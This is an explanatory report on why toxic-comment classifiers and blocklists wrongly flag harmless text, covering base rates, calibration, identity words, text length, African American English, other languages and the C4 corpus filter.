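# How text length, dialect and language affect false positives in toxic-comment classifiers

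## How a toxic-comment classifier decides, and what counts as a false positive

A toxic-comment classifier is a program that scores a text by how likely readers are to find it abusive. Newspapers, social networks and other websites use these programs because people post far more than moderators can read. A site usually sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it. The site may then hide the comment, push it down the page, remove it or send it to a human moderator. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags.

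False positives are more common in some kinds of text than in others. Some classifiers flag long texts more readily than short ones, others flag short texts more readily, and some miss abuse when a lot of harmless writing surrounds it. Several flag harmless comments in African American English (AAE, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use) more often than harmless comments in other varieties of English. Error rates also differ between languages.

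The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group such as a religion or a sex. Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, has been free to use since 2017 and became the standard tool for publishers and researchers. It stays in service until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

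### From human labels to a flag

A toxic-comment classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes this process for a classifier that detects personal attacks, a narrower category than toxicity, on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Suppose seven of ten said yes to an invented comment, "Read the source before you revert, you clown." The traditional method follows the majority and labels the comment an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the proportion, 0.7, as the label. Classifiers trained on proportions did better, even at predicting the majority vote.

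During training, the program breaks each comment into short fragments. The best version uses runs of one to five characters, which handle misspelled insults well. The program then adjusts its weights until its outputs come close to the raters' answers across tens of thousands of comments. The fragments of "clown" become associated with attacks. A later comment, "my uncle was a rodeo clown", contains the same fragments and may score higher than it should, depending on how many harmless uses of the word were in the training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported a real case of this kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. A model trained on Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

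The trained classifier gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. For a model trained on proportions of raters, a score of 0.7 is a prediction that seven in ten would call the comment an attack. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters miss.

The last step is setting the threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues were studying how common attacks are, so they chose 0.425, the point where false positives and missed attacks were equal in number and the total count of attacks came out right. A site that deletes whatever it flags would have reason to set a higher threshold, which cuts false positives but lets more abuse through. Unless the scores separate toxic and non-toxic comments perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors.

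### Measures of error

Two rates describe the errors at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of abusive texts that it does not flag.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen abusive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. The Wikipedia attack classifier reached about 0.97, higher than the pooled judgement of three crowd workers.

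A classifier with a high AUC can still produce too many false positives for one group. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) simulated a classifier that ranks comments perfectly within a group but scores all of that group's comments too high. AUC within the group was 1, but it fell to 0.76 when they compared the group's harmless comments with toxic comments from outside it. A threshold that works well for everyone else would then produce false positives inside the group. The paper considers groups mentioned in comments, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of writers.

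Calibration is about whether the score matches the real frequency of abuse. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 comments that it scores at 0.8 are abusive. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, used a common summary, the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by the model's confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and averages the gaps by bin size:

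ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where bin m holds nₘ of the N predictions. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. On messages from users, the best of them had an average error of 14.4%, when anything above 10% usually counts as poor. Several gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. Calibration can also differ between groups, and an overall figure may not show it. If comments in one dialect score 0.8 and turn out abusive only half the time, errors in the other direction elsewhere can cancel the difference out.

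### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 5% are toxic. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments and has a false positive rate of 5%. It therefore flags 40,000 of the 50,000 toxic comments and 47,500 of the 950,000 harmless ones. Of these 87,500 flags, 54% are wrong.

Nothing has malfunctioned here. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, so a small rate applied to the large pile outweighs a large rate applied to the small one. With p for the share of comments that are toxic (the base rate), the general formula is:

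share of flags that are wrong = FPR × (1 − p) / [FPR × (1 − p) + (1 − miss rate) × p]

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on p, the share of comments that are toxic. With the same two error rates, 86% of flags are wrong when 1% of comments are toxic, and 6% are wrong when half are toxic.

Real base rates are low. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found that 0.9% were attacks. Attacks made up 11.7% of their labelled data because they had added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacks, to give the classifier enough examples to learn from. At their chosen threshold, the FPR was 0.34%, but 37% of the flags were wrong. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day and found that hate speech made up 0.7% on average. They scored hate-speech classifiers by average precision,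 which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over possible thresholds. Average precision was 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The low base rate explains only part of the drop, because the classifiers also confused hate with ordinary offensive language, which was far more common.

Perspective's scores have the same problem. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Even if a score of 0.8 correctly meant an 80% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, or odds of 4 to 1, the odds on a site with 5% toxic comments would be 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

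According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter, yet about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both numbers are global and cover every kind of rule-breaking, not only abuse, so they don't show whose posts were wrongly removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the rate of mistakes was about the same in the following quarter, except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

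Suppose one group of writers posts 100,000 of the million comments and is no more abusive than anyone else, but its false positive rate is 10%, compared with 5% for other writers.

| | Everyone else | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 42,750 | 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 54% | 70% |

The group writes 10% of the comments and receives 18% of the wrong flags. A member who posts 20 harmless comments can expect two flags instead of one. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all 20 without a flag drops from 36% to 12%. The site's overall FPR rises only from 5% to 5.5%, so an operator who watches only that number could easily miss the group's higher error rate.

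### Harmless according to whom

All of these rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people disagree a lot about what is toxic. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. That figure is probably high for ordinary traffic, because the researchers oversampled comments with middling scores, where opinions split most. But even where Perspective put the likelihood of toxicity at 90%, only half of the participants agreed. Setting a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% for thresholds set by demographic group.

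The labels also depend on the instructions given to raters. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw's labelling scheme accepted either criterion alone, so the classifier learned from some comments labelled toxic that did not meet the published definition.

Relying on raters' labels to measure false positives is a serious problem for dialect. If raters mistake a friendly remark in African American English (AAE) for an insult, they label it toxic in the test data. A classifier that flags the remark is then counted as correct, and the measured false positive rate for AAE comes out too low. Wulczyn and colleagues conceded that they knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of an attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's editors.

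### Length, dialect and language

Researchers measure text length in words, sentences or tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. There is no fixed ratio between these counts. For example, a language that is rare in a model's training text usually breaks into more tokens per word, so a token limit cuts off text in that language after fewer words.

How a system handles a long text matters at least as much. It can give the whole text one score, in which case harmless sentences may weaken the effect of an abusive one (dilution). It can split the text into pieces and flag the whole if any piece scores too high, so each extra piece adds another chance of a false positive (accumulation). It can also score only the beginning. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, about 80 or 90 English words, and Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation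 left out this limit.

"Minority-language speakers" here means people who write in a dialect or language with little weight in a classifier's training data, so Arabic can qualify despite its hundreds of millions of speakers. In Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of tweets, the best classifiers averaged 23.1% precision for five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The amount of labelled data did not explain which languages and countries did well. Overlap between the targets of hate in the research datasets and those in the real tweets was a better predictor, though with only twelve samples that is suggestive at best.

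A classifier can be biased against texts that mention a group, whoever wrote them, or against a group's way of writing, even in texts that don't mention the group. "I am a gay man" is standard English, so a false positive on it comes from the word "gay". "He be working Sundays" is regular AAE for something a person does habitually. If a classifier scores it as more toxic than "he usually works Sundays", an identity word can't be the cause, because neither sentence contains one. Researchers can test for the first kind of bias by swapping identity words in a fixed sentence, but to test for the second they need real texts in the dialect and raters who understand it. Dixon and colleagues worked on identity words partly because a site often has no demographic information about its writers.

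### The same score in different uses

Dixon and colleagues also distinguish a biased score from an unfair outcome, because the harm depends on how a site uses the score. For example, a classifier might score comments containing the word "gay" too high. If a site removes everything above the threshold, discussing gay life there becomes harder. If moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word may appear sooner, which disadvantages people who didn't use it. If the site publishes the checked comments in batches, the bias may not affect any writer.

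Many systems fall somewhere between removal and review. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, an older help page for commenting software that news sites use, describes one built on Perspective. If a comment scores above the default threshold of 0.8, the writer sees a warning and can change the comment. If the new version still scores too high, it stays off the page until a moderator accepts or rejects it. A false positive in this system means the writer has to rewrite the comment or wait for a moderator. In a fast-moving discussion, a long wait is much like removal. A writer who sees the warning twice as often as others may also start avoiding their own dialect, or stop commenting.

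Human review catches some false positives, but it takes a lot of reading. In the worked example, moderators would have to check 87,500 of every million comments. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that catching more than 80% of the hate speech on Twitter with the best public classifiers would mean reviewing at least a tenth of all tweets, which came to 5.1 million a day for English alone. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most of the languages and countries they studied.

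## Comment length and identity words in the Wikipedia talk-page classifier

Dixon and colleagues investigated why classifiers gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, and whether extra training data could correct it. They used 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's talk (discussion) pages and a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a text to learn which short runs of words go with which label. Such a network can learn to tell a harmless use of "gay" from an insulting one, but only if its training data contains enough harmless uses.

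### Identity words in the training data

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, going by the 31,866 that Dixon and colleagues held back for testing. These three figures are enough to estimate what share of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

Roughly 58% of comments containing the word "gay" are toxic, though the inputs are rounded and the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 75%. In a training set of this size, that means about 640 comments with the word, of which about 370 are toxic. On this estimate, a network that treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity would be right more often than wrong.

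The same calculation gives very different results for other words on the list of 51 identity terms that Dixon and colleagues drew up.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
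| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The estimates for rare words are shaky. "Heterosexual" appeared in only about 40 comments.

This kind of imbalance probably does not fully explain false positives on identity words. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, used 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. About 18% of the comments that mentioned white people were toxic, compared with 10% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Yet false-positive rates tended to be highest for comments about gay or lesbian, Muslim, Jewish and Black people, not white people. Instead of adding data, Vaidya and colleagues trained a network to predict which identities a comment mentions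 as well as whether it is toxic, and they counted mistakes on harmless identity comments three times as heavily.

The problem also occurs outside English. In *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish*, Sigurbergsson and Derczynski (2019) found that their classifier wrongly flagged quite a few comments containing "svensken" ("the Swede"). Insults aimed at Swedes were common in its training data.

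### Why short harmless comments are at risk

Dixon and colleagues also plotted the share of toxic comments at each comment length. Toxic comments tended to be shorter than harmless ones, and the network was sensitive to length. The researchers don't explain how it detected length, but it could plausibly have used padding, the blank filler that programmers add to short texts so that every input is the same size. A network can learn to associate a lot of padding with toxicity, much as it learns to associate insults with toxicity.

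Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of short comments and 5% of long ones are toxic, and that a certain phrase is six times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, whatever their length. The phrase raises the odds that a short comment is toxic from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. For a long comment, it raises them from 1 to 19 to 6 to 19, or 24%. A classifier that outputs these probabilities and has a threshold of 0.5 flags every short comment containing the phrase and none of the long ones. The 40% of those short comments that are harmless become false positives. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem.

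Short comments in the Wikipedia data were more often toxic than long ones, which suggests that short harmless comments were at greater risk of false positives. This is the reverse of the common claim that long texts attract more of them. The extra risk is an inference from the training data and the network's sensitivity to length, because Dixon and colleagues did not publish false-positive rates by length. "I am a gay man" would have been at risk for both its length and its wording, since it has only five words and one of them is "gay", the identity word with the worst record.

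### Balancing the data at each length

To remedy this, Dixon and colleagues added enough harmless text containing each affected word to bring the proportion of toxic comments among those using the word in line with the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, and reported that balancing by length was especially important.

Suppose a word appears in 100 short comments, 80 of them toxic, and in 100 long comments, 30 of them toxic. Adding 900 harmless texts that contain the word lowers the overall toxic share from 55% to 10%. If all 900 are long, only 3% of the long texts are toxic, but 80% of the short ones still are. The network can then learn to treat the word as harmless in long texts and go on flagging it in short ones. If 700 of the added texts are short and 200 are long, the toxic share is 10% at both lengths.

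Harmless comments containing these words were rare, which had caused the problem and also made more of them hard to find. Dixon and colleagues instead added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They had 1,000 of the passages labelled as a check, and 99.5% were labelled harmless. The additions enlarged the training set by less than 4%. Based on the rounded figures above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 passages.

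Any extra text might have improved the classifier, so the team also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles added. They trained each of the three versions ten times because a neural network starts from random settings, which makes its results vary between runs.

The experiment had no fourth version that added the same identity words without regard to length. It therefore shows that the whole remedy worked better than adding random text, but not how much of the benefit came from balancing by length.

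### False-positive equality difference

Ordinary comments contain too few harmless uses of most identity words to measure a false-positive rate for each one. Dixon and colleagues therefore built 77,000 artificial sentences by putting identity words into templates. Half were harmless, such as "I am a <IDENTITY> person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all <IDENTITY>". For each version of the classifier they chose the threshold at which the false-positive rate equalled the miss rate on ordinary Wikipedia comments. They then applied that threshold to the artificial sentences and calculated:

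false-positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the false-positive rate over all the harmless template sentences, FPRₜ is the rate for those containing term t, and the sum runs over the terms. For three equally common terms with rates of 40%, 10% and 10%, the overall rate is 20%, so the equality difference is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. The equality difference would be 0 if every term had the same rate. The false-negative equality difference is the same sum calculated with miss rates.

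| | Original data | Random text added | Balanced by term and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Equality difference, misses | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The published sums of the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate presumably cover all ten training runs, because they exceed 51, the maximum for one classifier tested on 51 terms. On that reading, adding harmless text chosen to reduce false positives lowered the average gap from 14.5 percentage points to 10.4, a drop of a bit more than a quarter, while adding random text raised it slightly to 15.2. The harmless text barely affected accuracy on ordinary comments. Miss rates also became more even, although the text was aimed only at false positives.

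The equality difference measures only how unequal the rates are, so a classifier that flagged every harmless sentence would get a perfect 0. It is useful only alongside the rates themselves. Nearly all the template sentences are short, so the improvement applies to short, simple statements. The experiment gives no separate result for harmless comments of a few hundred words.

### Pinned AUC and its replacements

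An equality difference depends on the threshold, and Dixon and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't. AUC within a group was unsuitable because it misses a bias that raises all of the group's scores together. In their simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short", every comment containing "short" scored too high, yet AUC was 0.93 within each group. It fell to 0.79 when they pooled the three groups, which shows that there is a problem but not which group it affects.

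Their solution, pinned AUC, mixes a sample from one group with an equally large sample from the full collection and calculates AUC on the mixture:

pinned AUCₜ = AUC(sample of group t + equal-sized sample of everything)

In the simulation, pinned AUC was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short", so the metric correctly singled out "short". In the Wikipedia experiment, the sum of the gaps between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC was 6.37 at baseline, 4.07 with the balanced data and 6.84 with random text.

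Vaidya and colleagues decided against using pinned AUC in 2019, citing a finding by Borkan and colleagues that uneven distributions can distort it. The distortion arises because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons, and the weights depend on how many of the group's comments are toxic. There are four because AUC compares toxic comments with harmless ones, and in a mixed sample either can come from the group or from the full collection.

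Suppose a classifier's only mistake is to score harmless comments mentioning a group above half of the toxic comments from the full collection. About 8% of all Civil Comments posts are toxic. If 20% of the comments mentioning the group are toxic, roughly the share for Black people, pinned AUC is 0.93. If 6% are toxic, roughly the share for Christians, it is 0.86. The same mistake therefore looks less than half as serious for the group with the higher toxic share. The template sentences avoided this problem because every term went into the same mix of toxic and harmless templates, but in real comments the toxic share differs between groups.

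The replacement metrics make these comparisons separately. Subgroup AUC compares a group's toxic comments with the same group's harmless ones. BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC compares toxic comments from outside the group with harmless comments inside it, so it drops when the group's harmless comments score too high. In the simulation by Borkan and colleagues described in the previous section, these two metrics were 1 and 0.76. A generalised mean combines the results for all groups into one number.

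### Evidence on length from other comment classifiers

Sigurbergsson and Derczynski found a tendency opposite to the one in the Wikipedia data. They built classifiers for English and Danish, and their best English one tended to label longer posts offensive. They report an average length of 204.7 characters for "misclassified offensive samples" and 107.9 for those "misclassified not offensive". The first phrase could mean offensive posts that the classifier missed, but the figures support the reported tendency only if 204.7 is the average for harmless posts that it wrongly flagged. Although the study is mainly about Danish, these lengths appear to describe the errors of the English classifier, which flagged 16.5% of harmless posts and missed 35% of offensive ones.

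The suggested cause is the labelling rule. Any profanity made a post offensive, even a friendly one, so a longer post had more chances to earn the label. If each word has a probability q of being profane, independently of the others, the chance that a post of n words contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.5%, the chance is about 10% for a post of 20 words and 18% for one of 40. A classifier trained on such labels can fit them better by treating length as evidence of offence, just as the Wikipedia classifier could fit its labels better by treating brevity as evidence. This resembles accumulation, but the effect starts in the labels and the classifier learns it from them. Whether short or long harmless comments are more at risk depends on how length correlates with abuse in the training data.

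The averages are weak evidence of an effect of length, because the paper doesn't give the average length of harmless posts in the test set. If that was also about 205 characters, the false positives' average length would show no effect. Some of the false positives may not have been errors. For example, "Are you fucking serious?" was labelled inoffensive in the test set, although it should have counted as offensive under the labelling rule.

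Tita and Zubiaga (2021), in *Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection using Transformer Models*, found that the same model, tested on the same data, could have trouble with either short or long sentences depending on its training settings. They took two language models pretrained on text in many languages, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, trained them to recognise hate speech in English, tested them on French and read through the mistakes. When they trained mBERT for longer and at a higher learning rate, which makes larger adjustments at each step, many of the additional errors were on sentences of fewer than ten words. When they increased both settings further, mBERT made 497 errors on the 1,174 French texts, compared with 286 in the best version, and the problem was now longer sentences.

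XLM-RoBERTa had trouble with long hateful texts. Misclassifying a hateful text is a false negative, so this finding is closer to dilution than to a false positive. A short input limit may be a simpler explanation. Based on the lengths of their texts, Tita and Zubiaga judged a maximum input of 25 to 35 to be about right. The paper gives the unit as characters, although these models normally count tokens. In either unit, that limit would cut off the end of a long text, which may contain the hateful part.

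All of this is based on two people's reading of the errors, without a count of mistakes by length. False-positive rates for each range of text lengths would be much better evidence, but Dixon and colleagues, Sigurbergsson and Derczynski, and Tita and Zubiaga don't report them.

Some researchers avoid the question of length by discarding very short and long comments. For *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) collected 2.2 billion Reddit comments and dropped those under 15 or over 300 characters, citing earlier work on the limits of toxicity models for short and very long text. The lower limit removes remarks like "thanks a lot!". The upper limit is around 50 English words, close to the average comment length in the Civil Comments data, so "very long" here includes comments of ordinary length. The researchers distrusted the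 scores for the comments they dropped, but dropping them doesn't show how often those scores were wrong. Even within the limits, their manual check found that about 28% of the comments they counted as toxic were not.

### Comments that say "you"

Recent classifiers include general-purpose language models that researchers ask whether a comment is toxic. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven of these and seven older classifiers on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, using the majority vote of each comment's raters as the correct answer. The main result concerns second-person words such as "you" and "your". Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of harmless comments with none of these words and 51% of those with four or more. The rate for a single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, rose only from 6% to 10%. The rate for Detoxify, an older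 classifier trained on Wikipedia talk-page comments, rose from 2.6% to 8.4%.

Comment length does not explain the effect of "you". A comment has to be fairly long to contain the word four times, but when Yue sorted the comments into five bands of length, the rise in false flags appeared within every band. The analysis concentrates on where a comment stands in a conversation and uses length only as a check, so it does not establish whether long harmless comments get more false flags overall. They probably do with Haiku, since they have more room for second-person words.

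Editing the comments gave stronger evidence that the words themselves were responsible. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Across clearly harmless comments at least two replies down in a thread, changing the second person to the third cut Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. In a broader sample of harmless comments, the flag rate fell by about 5 percentage points when one word was replaced, 9 with two and 13 with three, but the drop was no larger with four or more.

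This bias made toxicity appear to rise as threads got deeper. People deep in a thread are usually answering someone, so they say "you" more. Second-person words appeared in 23% of harmless comments at the start of a thread and in 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of depth according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Among comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's false positives did not increase with depth.

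Yue proves an identity that separates the sources of such a distortion. Let L(Z) be the slope of toxicity on depth according to human labels, and L(Y) the slope according to the classifier. TPR is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. Then:

L(Y) − L(Z) = (TPR − FPR − 1) × L(Z) + S_FP + S_TP

The first term covers errors that are equally common at every depth. As long as the classifier flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones, these errors can flatten a trend but never reverse it. S_FP measures how much false positives increase or decrease with depth, and S_TP does the same for correct flags. For Haiku, S_FP accounted for 90% of the distortion.

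The identity holds for any slope of this kind, including one over comment length instead of reply depth. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic in each of seven equally large length bands. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments in every band, but flags 5% of harmless comments in the shortest band and one percentage point more in each longer band. Measured toxicity would then rise by 0.9 percentage points per band, although the true rate stays at 10%. In Yue's original version of this example, which uses reply depth, the classifier's agreement with human labels is 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and that figure alone doesn't reveal the problem.

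Attempts to correct Haiku with better instructions failed. An instruction that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the false trend steeper, from 1.24 to 1.50 points per level above the human figure. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised this to 2.07. Including the comment being answered also made the error worse.

Most of the older classifiers reacted much less to "you", but their false-positive rates were still up to 3.6 times as high for comments that mentioned an identity group as for comments that didn't. One of the seven classifiers was a version of Detoxify trained on data that Jigsaw had released to reduce this bias.

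Yue's remedy corrects the measurement without changing the classifier. A program selects the comments that most affect the slope and are hardest to predict, people label them, and the program uses their labels to correct the classifier's estimate. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

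## The C4 blocklist, which removed web documents for a single word

A blocklist is simpler than the classifiers described so far. It flags any text that contains a word on the list, regardless of context, and it needs no training, score or threshold. Because one match is enough, each added word is another chance for the text to be flagged.

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe how they built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages for training language models. They started with the April 2019 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and cleaned it with simple rules. They deleted lines without closing punctuation, discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, and dropped any page with a curly bracket because it probably contained computer code. They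 also used a blocklist of obscenities and dropped any page that contained a word on it.

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. It chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and acknowledged that the answer was subjective. A web page often has hundreds of words that could each match the list, while a search suggestion has only a few.

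Pages that matched stayed online, so their writers probably never knew. The pages were missing only from the text that language models learned from.

### How false positives accumulate

The formula in the previous section for the chance that a post contains a profanity also gives the blocklist's false-positive rate. Suppose each word in a harmless text has a chance q of being on the list, whatever the words around it. The chance that none of n words is on the list is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the blocklist flags the text in every other case:

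chance of a flag = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose 5 in 10,000 words of harmless text match the list in one dialect (q = 0.0005) and 10 in 10,000 match in another (q = 0.001), perhaps because speakers of the second dialect use a listed word in a friendly way.

| Length | FPR, first dialect | FPR, second dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 4.9% | 9.5% | 5 points |
| 1,000 words | 39.4% | 63.2% | 24 points |
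| 5,000 words | 91.8% | 99.3% | 8 points |

The gap is widest at about 1,390 words, where the filter removes 50% of texts in the first dialect and 75% in the second. It then narrows because the filter already removes most texts in the second dialect, while the removal rate for the first keeps rising. Even so, the second dialect's survival rate continues to fall relative to the first's. At 100 words, 95.1% of texts survive in the first dialect and 90.5% in the second. At 5,000 words, 8.2% survive in the first and 0.7% in the second, a ratio of about twelve to one.

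The formula assumes that matches are independent, but in practice they cluster. A writer who swears once will probably swear again, and a page on sexual health may use the word "sex" in every paragraph. For a given q, clustering lowers the false-positive rate, because many matches fall in texts that the filter would have removed anyway. If listed words in the second dialect always came in groups of five, there would be one group per 5,000 words, and the false-positive rate at 1,000 words would be about 18% instead of 63%.

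The gap can also persist because only some writers use listed words. Suppose 20% of writers in the first dialect and 40% in the second ever use one. As texts get longer, the false-positive rates rise toward 20% and 40% but can't exceed them, so the gap settles at 20 percentage points.

The damage also depends on how much text a single match removes. Raffel and colleagues deleted only the line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages had a warning to switch it on. If they had treated obscenities the same way, a 20-word line would have had a 1% chance of deletion in the first dialect and a 2% chance in the second, however long the page was. Safety classifiers that flag a whole text if they flag any chunk of it accumulate false positives as the text gets longer, as the blocklist did.

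### What the blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This fits the idea that longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, although pages on subjects that attract listed words may also be longer for other reasons.

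Matches seem to cluster heavily within pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same list to single sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned named people. It removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the people's gender and origin. The rate for Western men was 2.3%. If each sentence on a 20-sentence page independently had that chance of a match, the page would have a 37% chance of removal, but the list removed only 7.6% of pages from C4. The comparison is rough, since the sentences came from a later crawl and all contained names. The most common match in them was "dick", perhaps partly because some of the people were called Dick.

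It is less clear how many of the removed pages were harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other groups contained hate speech, while others covered medicine, religion, law and infant care. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, so most of the removals in that sample were roughly the kind the filter was meant to make.

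Readers who judged single sentences were much more critical of filters like this one. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content flagged by four filters, including the Shutterstock list. The figure would probably be lower for ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed.

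To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates how closely each page's words match the English of four demographic groups, and assigned the page to the group with the highest score. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as AAE and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of White-aligned pages and 7.2% of the rest. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were White-aligned and 0.07% were AAE.

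Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Data Caricatures*. Using the same program, they counted 447,032 AAE pages without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Both percentages are removal rates, not false-positive rates, because some of the removed pages really were obscene.

Dodge and colleagues report no control for length or genre. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap in removal rates. If blocklisted words were equally common in both groups and occurred independently, AAE pages would have to be about 8.5 times as long as White-aligned ones to produce removal rates of 42% and 6.2%. In the samples that Deas and colleagues took from another web corpus, the AAE texts were about a third shorter.

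Genre is a more serious concern because song lyrics often contain words on the blocklist. Deas and colleagues searched the AAE pages for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a large collection of hip-hop lyrics. They found such runs in nearly 15% of the AAE pages in C4 without the blocklist and 12% with it. Together with the page counts, these shares imply that the filter removed about half of the pages with lyrics and 35% of the others. Lyrics therefore explain only a little of the high removal rate, unless the collection missed many songs. Other genres, such as pornography, could still explain part of it.

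The result may also be partly circular. The blocklist includes a reclaimed form of the n-word, which Dodge and colleagues note is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. If the dialect program associates this word with AAE, as seems likely, the same word can cause a page to be both labeled AAE and removed.

### How well the program detects AAE

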